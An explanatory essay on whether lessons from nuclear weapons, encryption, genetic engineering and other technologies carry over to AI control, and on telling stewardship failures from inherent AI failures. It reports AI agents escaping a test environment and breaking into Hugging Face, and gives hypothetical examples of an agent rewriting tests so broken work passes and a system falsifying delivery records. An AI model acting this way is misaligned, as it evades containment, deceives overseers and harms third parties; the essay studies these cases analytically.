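# Lessons from past technologies for controlling AI, and the difference between human failures and failures of AI systems

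## Background: the two questions and why they are connected

People who debate how to control artificial intelligence (AI) often use historical analogies to earlier technologies. They cite nuclear weapons, which few states possess; medicines, which companies may not sell until a regulator approves them; aviation, where investigators study crashes; or genetic engineering, whose practitioners once paused their own experiments. They infer from such cases that a method that worked before will work for AI, or that AI will slip out of control as some earlier technology did. Whether the analogy holds depends a good deal on what goes wrong with AI. People may misuse or neglect a system, or the system may behave in ways that careful people did not intend.

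The argument intensified in the autumn of 2026. In July, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had escaped their closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asked the United Nations Security Council for common safety standards. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, whose government had convened the meeting, cited nuclear technology as the precedent: "Just as with the atom back then, the international community must now regulate AI" (quoted in Financial Express, *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*). In October Altman described three possible futures to OpenAI's staff. He seemed to favour an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors the use of nuclear energy, according to a Brazilian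 account of the meeting, Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível" na evolução da inteligência artificial*.

People draw very different advice about AI from the history of nuclear weapons. In June, the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, defended the US government's restrictions on releasing the most advanced models by calling their capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons", as The Straits Times reported in *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. In 2024, a US commission on relations with China had told Congress to race for advanced AI by launching a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Kluth's newspaper column of September 2026, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, uses the Cold War to explain why rivals who would all be safer going slowly keep speeding up. Because people can cite nuclear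 history both for holding back and for racing, it can't settle the choice until someone says which feature of it matters.

Critics answered that the comparison with nuclear weapons misleads. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay for the defence site War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) accepts part of it, including the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals, but points out that states guard their warheads while AI companies earn money by spreading their models as widely as they can. An essay in Foreign Affairs, which the Romanian news site Digi24 summarised in *„Norocul se poate epuiza”* ("Luck can run out"), objects that inspectors can count and track nuclear material far better than the components of AI, and that the nuclear record owes more to luck and pressure from the superpowers than its admirers allow. Before the incidents of 2026, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation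 Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* had already argued that the nuclear model raises false hopes of stopping AI's spread, because AI is a general-purpose technology.

Some sceptics of the nuclear comparison still draw lessons from history. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses early nuclear research, genetic engineering and the lie detector. It grants that none of them matches AI perfectly, but concludes that citizens and governments can govern AI because people make it. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a discussion between two scholars of nuclear policy, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that the more urgent task is for states to govern AI at home before they attempt international frameworks. The US government rejects a global scheme for a different reason. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security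 Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", as The Indian Express reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

### What an AI model is, and who handles it

The remark about understanding is partly right. An engineer who programs a cash machine writes down its rules, such as keeping the card after three wrong PINs, and anyone who can read the program can find them. Developers of large AI models instead begin with a network of billions of numbers, set more or less at random, and show it a passage of text with the continuation hidden. The network produces a guess. A training program compares the guess with the real continuation and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the next guess a little closer. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

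In later rounds the model answers questions or attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the results, and the training program adjusts the numbers again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer chooses the data, the tasks and the scoring, but does not specify the behaviour line by line. The resulting behaviour can differ from what the developer intended, because a score measures only what the check can detect. Nobody can predict what the model will do in a new situation just by reading the finished numbers. Researchers can trace parts of its inner workings, but they mostly learn how it will behave by testing it.

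Not knowing how a technology works rules out only those methods of control that depend on inspecting its design. Governments can still require trials, limit use and keep records of what went wrong, so this ignorance does not put AI beyond their control, contrary to what Kratsios suggested. Doctors, for example, gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, how it works. A law could also remove some of the ignorance by ending corporate secrecy, which Issues in Science and Technology lists among the sources of AI's opacity, alongside technical complexity and processes that nobody can explain.

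Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called weights, which are the valuable part of the model. A thief or customer who has a copy and suitable computers can run the model and train it further without the developer's help, and the developer still has the original. This is one reason to doubt that lessons from controls on physical goods apply to AI. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* (Sherman, 2026) observes that export controls have historically worked far less well for software and data than for goods that must be physically shipped across a border. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep them on their own computers and sell access over the internet, which lets them refuse a customer or withdraw the model later.

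A model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions over many steps. The model writes a command, such as "open this file" or "load this web page", and a surrounding program executes it and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next command. An agent sent to fix a software bug might read dozens of files, change several, run the software, find a new error and start again. The person who assigned the task may see little of what happens between the instruction and the final result. A reader can ignore a wrong sentence from a chatbot, but an agent may already have deleted a file by the time someone notices its mistake.

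The developer of such a system trains the model, the deployer puts it to work in a product or service, and the user gives it tasks. If a bank buys access to a model and builds an assistant for its customers, the AI company is the developer, the bank is the deployer and the customer is the user. Each of them can be careless in a different way. One organisation can also fill all three roles. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had trained the agents, set them running and given them their task, so no customer or criminal played a part in causing the harm.

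### Four things that "control" can mean

Much of the disagreement over whether anyone can control AI arises because people use "control" to mean several different things. One is a government limiting who has a technology. For example, pharmacists may give morphine only to people with a prescription. The US government tried this with AI on 12 June 2026, when it placed an export control on Anthropic's two most powerful models and forced the company to cut off access to them. Two weeks later it allowed a limited group of American partners to use one of the models, as The Straits Times reported.

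It may instead let anyone buy the product but set conditions for its sale. For example, any parent can buy a child's car seat, but the manufacturer must first show that the design survives a crash test. Amodei made this type of request to the Security Council when asking for common global standards for testing AI models, though a standard becomes a condition of sale only when some authority can forbid the sale of a model that fails.

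Supervision of use begins after a product is sold. Drivers, for example, need a licence, and the police watch how they drive. Supervision can cover one use of a device and miss another, as happened with the polygraph, or lie detector. According to Issues in Science and Technology, American judges kept polygraph results out of court from the 1920s on because scientists did not generally accept the method. Judges did not oversee employers in this way, and a 1983 report to Congress estimated that, outside the federal government, employers gave more than a million polygraph tests a year for hiring. For AI, Altman asked the Security Council for "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). A supervisor could learn from such reports what deployed systems do.

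Lastly, control can mean being able to stop the technology. An escalator has a red button at each end, and a passenger who sees a caught shoelace can press it without knowing anything about motors. With AI, this depends on where the weights are. A company that runs a model on its own machines can switch it off, and the June order worked because Anthropic could do so, but nobody can switch off copies that strangers have already downloaded. Timing also matters, since a stop button helps only if someone notices the trouble before the agent has finished.

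A technology can be controlled in one of these senses but not in another. Almost any adult may own a car, for example, but manufacturers may not sell cars that fail the safety rules. This distinction resolves some of the dispute over nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers warns against false hopes of controlling the spread of models, which is a concern about who has them. It leaves open whether a regulator could set conditions for selling them. Gibbons is concerned with both possession and the ability to stop. The US military requires warheads to stay "safe, secure, and under positive control", and Gibbons doubts that anyone can hold widely distributed AI models to that standard.

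### The two questions

The first question is whether the methods people used to control past technologies also work for AI. The second is whether harm from AI comes from people or from the system itself.

The company heads already treat the causes separately. Yeni Safak reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* that Amodei warned the Security Council about terrorists who might use AI to create biological weapons, and about capabilities that outrun developers' ability to control them. He asked for tests of both "loss of control risks and misuse risks". Police and export officials have long dealt with people who intend harm, but loss of control can happen without anyone intending it. Harm caused by people's misuse or negligence is a stewardship failure, while harm caused by the behaviour of a system that people made and used with reasonable care is an inherent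 failure.

Why the cause of a failure matters when choosing a method of control can be seen by comparing two cases. In the first, a manufacturer dissolves a useful drug in a toxic liquid and sells it as a syrup without testing the mixture. In the second, a software company asks an AI agent to make a program run faster, with automatic tests to check that the program still works. The agent breaks the program and then rewrites the tests so that they pass, which nobody at the company wanted or told it to do.

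A rule that the maker must test before selling works well for the syrup, because it is as toxic in the laboratory as in the patient and testing one bottle shows whether the whole batch is safe. The rule works less well for the agent, whose behaviour varies with the task and the setting. A trial covers only the situations that the testers thought of, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Limiting who has the product would keep the syrup from patients and a capable agent from a terrorist, but it doesn't help here because the company that has the agent is honest. Supervision is also harder with the agent. When patients fall ill from the syrup, a doctor can report it, but the agent's cheating looks like success because every test has passed. The company can stop the agent immediately, but someone must first have a reason to do so.

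Penalties also work differently in the two cases. If a court fines the syrup's manufacturer, other manufacturers will test their solvents, because they already know how and now have a motive. A court cannot fine an agent, but it can fine the developer, which may then train and watch its agents more carefully. If the developer does not know how to train an agent that never cheats, though, a stronger motive will lead to caution or delay but will not by itself solve the problem. Many of the older methods work by giving people reasons to do what they already know how to do, so they carry over best to harms that people cause through malice or neglect. It is harder to say how far they apply to other harms.

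It is not always easy to tell who or what caused a harm. Gibbons writes of the Hugging Face break-in that people at OpenAI did not secure the test environment well enough. That is a lapse in custody, a subject on which nuclear history offers many lessons. But in the same passage Gibbons also stresses how the agents organised themselves to finish a task their testers had thought impossible. A stronger enclosure is most of the answer if the lapse was the main cause. But if the main cause was the agents' behaviour, the enclosure would only contain the problem, and the same behaviour may appear again when the agents work for customers.

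## When a historical analogy supports a conclusion

The forum post *Analogy bank for AI safety* includes the argument that AI may do more harm than good, as cigarettes do, and that governments should therefore regulate AI as they regulate cigarettes. This argument has the same parts as every historical analogy. Cigarettes are the source case, the past technology used for comparison, and AI is the target case. The feature they share is the danger of net harm, and the conclusion carried over to AI is regulation. The post adds that the two cases need to be similar only in the relevant ways. Most disputes about AI and history are over which similarities are relevant.

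The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument by analogy. The source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too, or one like it. Unlike the conclusion of a proof, this conclusion can be false even when the premises are true. The philosopher Mary Hesse set such arguments out in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. For Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets may have inhabitants, one column lists facts about the Earth and the other lists facts about Mars: each orbits the sun, turns on an axis and has at least one moon. The rows show how the planets are similar. The Earth's column should also explain why the Earth has life, but it barely does, because nobody in 1785 could show that moons or rotation have anything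 to do with living things.

Adding more similarities does not fill that gap. For example, researchers have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes simple life on Mars a little more plausible. Mars today is bitterly cold, so it resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But the case for life on Mars today is weaker, because the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of the cold.

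A few British court cases illustrate the same point in law. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The maker could foresee such harm, and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. Judges later extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But it did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. The law treats the lift like the ginger beer, even though a lift looks far more like a crane, because a passenger cannot inspect the machinery.

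Hesse turned this into a condition that the shared features must cause the outcome in the source case. She also required some observable similarity, and she ruled out any analogy whose target is known to lack something essential to the source. The philosopher Paul Bartha later proposed two looser conditions. The shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome in the source, which Bartha calls "prior association". There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would prevent this, which he calls "potential for generalization".

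Bartha's connection need not be causal, and some good analogies work without a known cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory kind, so he guessed that it would attract lightning too. But he concluded, "Let the experiment be made." A government cannot quickly test an AI treaty, and a bad one may be hard to undo. Policymakers often have to rely on an analogy without such a test, and a historical analogy is only as good as the evidence that the shared features produced the outcome. No formula can replace that evidence. The philosopher John Norton argues that only facts about the particular case can support an analogy, and Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal scheme.

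The cigarette argument does not yet pass this test. The danger of net harm explains why governments wanted to regulate cigarettes, but not why any of their measures worked. A tax reduces smoking because people buy fewer packets when the price goes up. Anyone who uses this analogy to support a tax on AI has to show that a higher price would also reduce the harm from AI.

### Scoring AI against four earlier technologies

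*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for the research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on four features that may affect how well governments and others can control a technology. "Dual use" here means having both civilian and military uses.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
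|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column describes genetic engineering around 1975, when biologists met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume experiments they had voluntarily halted.

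The four cases in the table are too few to separate the effects of four features. Encryption is the only one of the four technologies without controllable physical assets, and the one whose spread the US government tried and failed to restrict. The lack of physical assets may explain that failure, but encryption also differs from nuclear technology in its low barriers and from genetic engineering in its military use.

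Vermeer's account of how each control worked is better evidence than the scores. Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons focused on things inspectors can watch, such as fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction), weapons tests and missiles. Export controls on encryption failed because people kept sharing algorithms and free software. In both cases, readers can see how physical assets, or the lack of them, led to the result.

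Genetic engineering also gets a "yes" for physical assets, but Vermeer attributes the success of the 1970s moratorium to a fairly small community of researchers who agreed about the risks, which is not one of the four features in the table. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes, in breach of Chinese regulations and despite earlier public warnings. The work still depended on embryos and patients, which are physical assets, but by Vermeer's account more people now had a stake in the research, more money was involved, and the debate had moved from safety to ethics, where agreement is harder to reach. A "yes" in the table therefore means only that a feature was present, whether or not it had any effect.

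Vermeer describes three AI scenarios instead of giving AI its own column, because AI takes too many forms. Scoring three kinds of AI on the same features shows how much the form matters.

| Feature | Most capable models, weights kept by the developer | Capable models with published weights | Modest models for low-stakes work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | Yes | Few |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Slight |
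| High barriers | Yes | No, for those who only run or adapt them | No |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes, in part: chips and data centres | Few, once copies have spread | Few |
| Closest earlier technology | Nuclear technology | Encryption | Internet, loosely |

Training one of the most capable models requires many specialised chips, housed in buildings that an inspector could find. Vermeer thinks that parts of nuclear governance may be useful for such AI, including something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), provided that all parties agree on which risks to prevent. For a model that poses little danger, such as one that drafts routine letters, Vermeer would leave most of the governance to private bodies that set standards by consensus, as engineers did for the internet.

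Published weights score the same as encryption on every line. Vermeer takes encryption as a warning against aggressive controls, and suggests that when AI is both dangerous and easy to obtain, governments should follow the example of genetic engineering, where trusted scientific bodies built agreement on what is acceptable. This advice does poorly on Bartha's second condition. The genetic engineering moratorium of the 1970s held among people who agreed about the danger, and Vermeer says that AI researchers have no such agreement. When an open letter called for a pause in AI development in 2023, developers ignored it, including many who had signed it. Vermeer concedes that consensus may not be possible. The match with encryption is good evidence that export rules will not remove copies already in circulation, but it does not show what governments should do instead.

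A model can also move from the first column to the second overnight, if its developer publishes the weights or a thief takes them.

The "Yes" in the risk row covers both a terrorist who obtains a model and an agent that does damage while its lawful owner is running it, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The nuclear comparison is much more relevant to the first danger than to the second.

### What a comparison can do when the cases differ

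In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology has several uses that do not depend on close similarity, and that the many writers who have rejected the comparison outright because the technologies are so different overlook them. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports that apply nuclear history or theory to AI governance, and followed up their references. The search yielded 43 works on four subjects: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules.

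Hatz left out works that did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendation for AI. Those criteria are sensible in a review of lessons, but they exclude some of the works most likely to conclude that there is no lesson. The 43 works are therefore evidence of how scholars use the comparison, but not of how often it misleads them.

Hatz describes how a historical analogy can supply concepts. During the Cold War, mutual assured destruction meant that neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the idea to AI as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back from rushing to build superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's AI facilities. The older concept helps identify what to ask about AI, such as whether each side can see how far the other has got, and whether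 it could damage the other's data centres and would dare to do so. The answers depend entirely on facts about AI and the states that build it.

The same goes for a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues, which combines features of nuclear arms races with features of races for patents. In it, spending on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. This prediction follows from the model's assumptions about competitors and doesn't depend on the history of nuclear weapons.

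History can also widen the range of options people consider. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written for the US government, proposed that an international body control nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. Some scholars cite it to show that equally radical plans for AI deserve consideration. They need very little similarity between nuclear technology and AI, because they claim only that serious people once considered a plan this radical. The report is not evidence that states would accept such a plan. Soon after it was written, the United States put a plan to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

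Hatz's claim is hard to defend for warnings, because a warning is a prediction. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. Ord infers that key ideas in AI would leak at a similar rate, so developers should not count on secrecy to keep rivals behind while they put off safety work until just before they reach powerful AI. The argument is good only if the conditions that let the secrets out in the 1940s are also present now: many people who know the secrets, a determined foreign intelligence service, and ideas small enough to carry away. The match seems close on all of these, so the warning is persuasive, but only because it passes the ordinary test.

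Hatz also gives another kind of warning, based on the differences between AI and earlier technologies. Inspectors can track uranium but not software, so an "IAEA for AI" may not work. Because of this difference, the IAEA's record gives little reason to expect success with AI, but inspection wouldn't necessarily fail, since inspectors might find something else to count. Mauricio Baker, one of the scholars in the review, argues that they could count chips.

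According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, calling a conclusion plausible can mean either that it is worth investigating or that it has some degree of probability. Concepts and options only need to be worth investigating, and a historical case only loosely similar to AI can supply them. To support a prediction, the analogy still needs a causal link that holds in both cases.

Critics of an analogy can also get the history wrong. They often say that AI, unlike nuclear technology, has no clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. But Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line lay. Röhrlich also finds it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. It took more than a decade after the war to set up the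 first international nuclear authority. So a lesson such as "states will agree on AI once there has been a disaster" rests on a doubtful account of nuclear history.

### How the choice of comparison sways people

A poor analogy can still affect a decision. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and noted what each brings to a policymaker's attention. They cover what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for and what side effects it has. Comparing AI to a field of science emphasizes the freedom to publish. Comparing it to a strategic asset like nuclear weapons emphasizes races between states and the spread of the technology. Comparing it to a product makes product-safety law seem suitable, although that law may miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing the system.

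A court's choice of analogy can affect whether a company is liable for its chatbot's errors. American law shields websites from liability for what their users post. A judge who likens a chatbot to a search engine might extend some of that protection to the company, whereas one who treats the chatbot as producing its own content would leave the company liable.

Maas holds that a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for descriptions such as "AI is a brain", which make up most of the 55 metaphors, but not for historical analogies that contain a forecast. For example, events could disprove the claim that export controls will stop the spread of model weights because they slowed the spread of bombs.

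It is hard to say how much difference the wording makes. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) had 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with identical crime figures. When asked what the city should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56% of the virus group. Only 15 people identified the metaphor as an influence on their answer. In a second experiment, which changed only the word "beast" or "virus", the figures were 71% and 54%. The gap disappeared when people gave a synonym for one of the two words and then read a report without the metaphor, so the word seems to affect answers only when it describes the crime. In their later experiments, reported in *Natural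 Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), people also chose different solutions from a ready-made list depending on the metaphor.

Other researchers then failed to find the effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments that added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and made the last one large enough to detect a small effect. Reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whichever word they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, responded that public opinion on crime had shifted. They ran two new experiments and again found that the metaphors had an influence.

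The gap of 18 percentage points thus comes from one time and one text, and nobody should expect the same number elsewhere. Maas points out that most people who read about a virus still wanted enforcement. The participants had also spent only a few minutes on an imaginary city, and officials who work on AI for months may be harder to sway. Still, few participants noticed what had swayed them, which is uncomfortable.

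### The case against analogies

Hatz reports that several people who argue from nuclear history acknowledge its limits as evidence, since there is only one such history and no control group. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. Vermeer counts this as a success for governance. Perhaps it was, but nobody can test whether the number would have been much higher without the treaties.

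Historians can partly make up for this by tracing, step by step, how a measure had its effect, or by comparing the same field at two times, such as genetic engineering in 1975 and 2018. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright accepts that scientists can sometimes generalise from a single careful experiment if they control the materials and know the background conditions well. Historians seldom have either advantage, so one case is usually much better evidence that something can happen than that it will. South Africa dismantled its nuclear arsenal, which proves that a state can give up such weapons but is only weak evidence of how many others would.

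The cases people remember are also a selective sample. Vermeer chose the four technologies mainly because influential people were already citing them, and people cite dramatic cases. The International Telegraph Union is far less famous than the atomic bomb. States founded it in 1865 because messages crossed borders and needed common rules, and Röhrlich puts it near the start of a long line of such bodies. A researcher can reduce the bias by choosing cases for a feature they share with AI before looking at how they turned out, and by including failures, as Vermeer did with encryption, but cases that left few records will still be missing.

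The most sweeping complaint is that a debater can find an analogy for any conclusion. In the post *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) objects that people keep mistaking analogies for arguments, and so believe that someone has a specific and credible model of AI when no such model exists. Barnett also argues that people who worry about AI apply a double standard. They reject a comparison with Google Maps because engineers wrote the code that determines what it does, but they are less strict with their own comparison, in which future AI is to humans as humans are to chimpanzees.

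Barnett is right about the double standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes the same habit more generally. Advocates of an analogy emphasize the similarities, and critics emphasize the differences. But the conclusions people draw from rival analogies can both be true. Those who want a new Manhattan Project infer that concentrating money and talent will produce advanced AI sooner, while those who want an inspectorate infer that rivals can keep an agreement if outsiders can check it. The first claim is about speed and the second is about verification, so each needs its own evidence.

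Two analogies sometimes support opposite conclusions. The history of nuclear weapons suggests that limits on who may have a powerful AI model can hold, at least for a time, while the history of encryption suggests that they won't. The relevant difference is that someone who obtains encryption software can easily copy it and pass it on, which isn't true of nuclear weapons. Published model weights can be copied just as easily, so encryption is the better analogy for them. If a model exists only on its developer's machines, whether the limits hold depends on how well the developer guards the weights.

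## Telling a stewardship failure from an inherent failure

Knowing whether a harm came from people or from the system helps in choosing a remedy. Guarding a model's weights protects the model from theft, for example, but doesn't fix a fault in the model, because the lawful owner's copy has the fault too.

A harm is a stewardship failure if anyone who made, deployed, used or regulated the technology caused it through misuse or negligence. It is an inherent failure only if all these people took reasonable care and meant no harm, and the system's own behaviour still caused it. Reasonable care is the care a competent person in the same position would have taken, given what people could know at the time. A builder who lined a school with asbestos met that standard in 1900 but not in 1990. The same harm can therefore begin as an inherent failure and become a stewardship failure once the danger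 is known.

Misuse means using a system to do harm against its developer's intentions. In 2023, for example, users of the online forum 4chan used a company's voice-cloning software to imitate celebrities saying hateful and violent things. Hoffmann (2025) describes the case in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of AI incidents for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care to prevent harm that nobody wants.

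Harm by design is neither a stewardship failure nor an inherent failure, because the technology does what its makers and customers want. Examples include weapons and the apps some developers sell that turn photographs of real women into fake nudes. The dispute in these cases is over whether the law should allow anyone to build such things.

Malfunction and misalignment describe the system's behavior, not people's. A system malfunctions when it does its intended job badly, as when a navigation app directs a driver into a lake because its map is wrong. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a parcel-tracking system trained to score well on punctuality might learn to raise its score by marking parcels as delivered before they arrive. Either fault can occur with or without negligence. If the delivery company knew about the false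 entries and kept the system running, the harm to its customers is a stewardship failure as well as a case of misalignment.

### A two-way test

To tell whether a harm was a stewardship failure or an inherent one, it helps to ask whether putting careful, well-meaning people in charge of the same system would have prevented it, or whether giving the same people a better-behaved system would have.

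| | A better-behaved system would have prevented the harm | A better-behaved system would not have |
|---|---|---|
| Careful people would have prevented the harm | Shared failure | Stewardship failure |
| Careful people would not have | Inherent failure | Neither change is enough |

A shared failure is still a stewardship failure in the strict sense, since somebody was careless, but mending the system would also help.

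The test needs two limits. The careful people may know only what people could have known at the time, since people who knew everything would prevent every failure. The better system must be the same product doing its intended job properly, since a different product could also prevent almost any failure.

Suppose a man shoots his neighbour in an argument. This is a stewardship failure, because the neighbour would be alive if a peaceful person had owned the gun, but would still be dead if the angry man had owned a better-made one. A gun that could detect people and block shots at them would also have saved the neighbour, but that is a different product. If the gun had instead gone off when its owner dropped it with the safety catch on, the failure would be inherent, so the test sorts particular events rather than whole technologies.

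When a car's brakes fail on a hill, one has to imagine a more careful garage and manufacturer as well as a more careful driver, because all three had the car in their care. Considering only the driver would make the failure look inherent, since even the most careful driver would have crashed, and the same driver with working brakes would not have. If the garage skipped an inspection that would have revealed worn brake pads, the failure is shared, and compulsory inspections would prevent many like it. If the cause was a flaw deep in the metal that no inspection could have found, the failure is inherent, and engineers have to provide the remedy.

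The third example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether a defendant would offend again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 18,000 people. Hoffmann reports that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly labelled white defendants as low-risk twice as often as black defendants. After an appeal reduced one defendant's sentence, a judge admitted that the score had increased the original sentence.

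Careful people would have prevented much of this harm. A court could have compared the errors by race before using the scores, as journalists later did from outside. A better score would also have helped, so the failure lay partly in the score and partly in how people used it. But defining a better score is harder than it looks.

Suppose that 500 of every 1,000 defendants in one group reoffend, and 200 of every 1,000 in another. A program flags 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second, and 60% of those flagged in each group reoffend, so a flag means the same in both. But the program wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in the first group who never reoffend (40%), and only 80 of the 800 in the second (10%). As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot give a flag the same meaning in both groups while also wrongly flagging the same share of non-reoffenders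 and missing the same share of reoffenders. Somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters before anyone can say that a better-behaved system would have prevented the harm.

### Is every AI failure a human failure?

Some people would reject the whole exercise, on the ground that machines do not build or release themselves. Their argument has four steps.

1. People built every AI system and put it to use.
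2. If they had built it differently, or had not used it, the harm would not have happened.
3. When a person could have prevented a harm by acting differently, the harm is that person's failure.
4. Therefore every harm from AI is a human failure.

The first two steps are true, but the third is too broad. A surgeon whose patient dies of an allergy that no test could have detected would have prevented the death by refusing to operate, but that doesn't make the death the surgeon's failure. The third step is plausible if limited to harms that the person had good reason to foresee. But then the conclusion follows only if the people behind AI systems always had good reason to foresee the harm, and that depends on the case.

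Often the organisations responsible did have good reason to suspect a fault. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care to give people with disabilities. Many people lost hours although their health had not changed, and they complained. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme. According to Hoffmann, neither the agency nor the software supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the algorithm. The fault was in the software, but ignoring the complaints was negligent. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of privacy and ethical incidents involving AI, traces many of them to organisations' poor decisions and failures to comply with the law. Releasing a system with a known flaw is also negligent, however hard the flaw is to fix.

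A defender of the argument can add that developers of large AI models know the models will misbehave somehow, even if they cannot say how. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park is to blame even if nobody knew whom it would bite. This is a good reply when the possible harm is very grave, because the careful choice may then be not to release the system at all. It is less convincing for ordinary products, since every carmaker knows that some of its cars will have defects, and few people think that selling any car is negligent.

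Calling both cases human failures also suggests that the same measure would prevent them. A fine can deter developers from skipping a known safeguard to save money. But if nobody yet knows how to train an agent that never rewrites its own tests, someone has to do the research, or companies have to keep such agents away from work where cheating would be dangerous.

Whether a failure is inherent or one of stewardship does not settle who should pay for the harm. Under English law, the keeper of a tiger must pay for almost any injury it causes, even if the keeper was careful. A legislature could likewise make the developers of AI models pay compensation for inherent failures.

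### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse left out a third category. They defined misuse as people using AI unethically, and accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. They argued that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. Their historical example is the railways of 1914. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended, but some historians think that Europe's interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped to bring about the First World War.

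Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this third category structural risk, and they distinguish it from misuse and accidents by what one would have to change to reduce the danger. Misuse could be reduced by changing a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, and accidents by changing an engineer's skill, patience or caution. With structural risk, changing any one person would leave the danger about the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to know why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

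This is close to the two-way test, but that test separates two kinds of accident that Zwetsloot and Dafoe group together. Their remedy for an accident is a better engineer, so their category of accidents includes both those caused by an engineer's carelessness and those that happened even though the engineer did everything anyone knew how to do.

Their example of a structural cause is a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that frequent braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. By the two-way test this is a stewardship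 failure, because careful engineers with the same car would have left the brake on. But replacing one engineer might not have been enough, because a successor would have faced the same pressure. A safety rule that also bound Uber's competitors would have eased that pressure.

Other structural risks belong in the last cell of the table, where neither change is enough. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a future in which AI helps states track each other's missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons to a surprise attack might strike first in a crisis. The AI would have worked as intended, and every government might have wanted only to defend itself.

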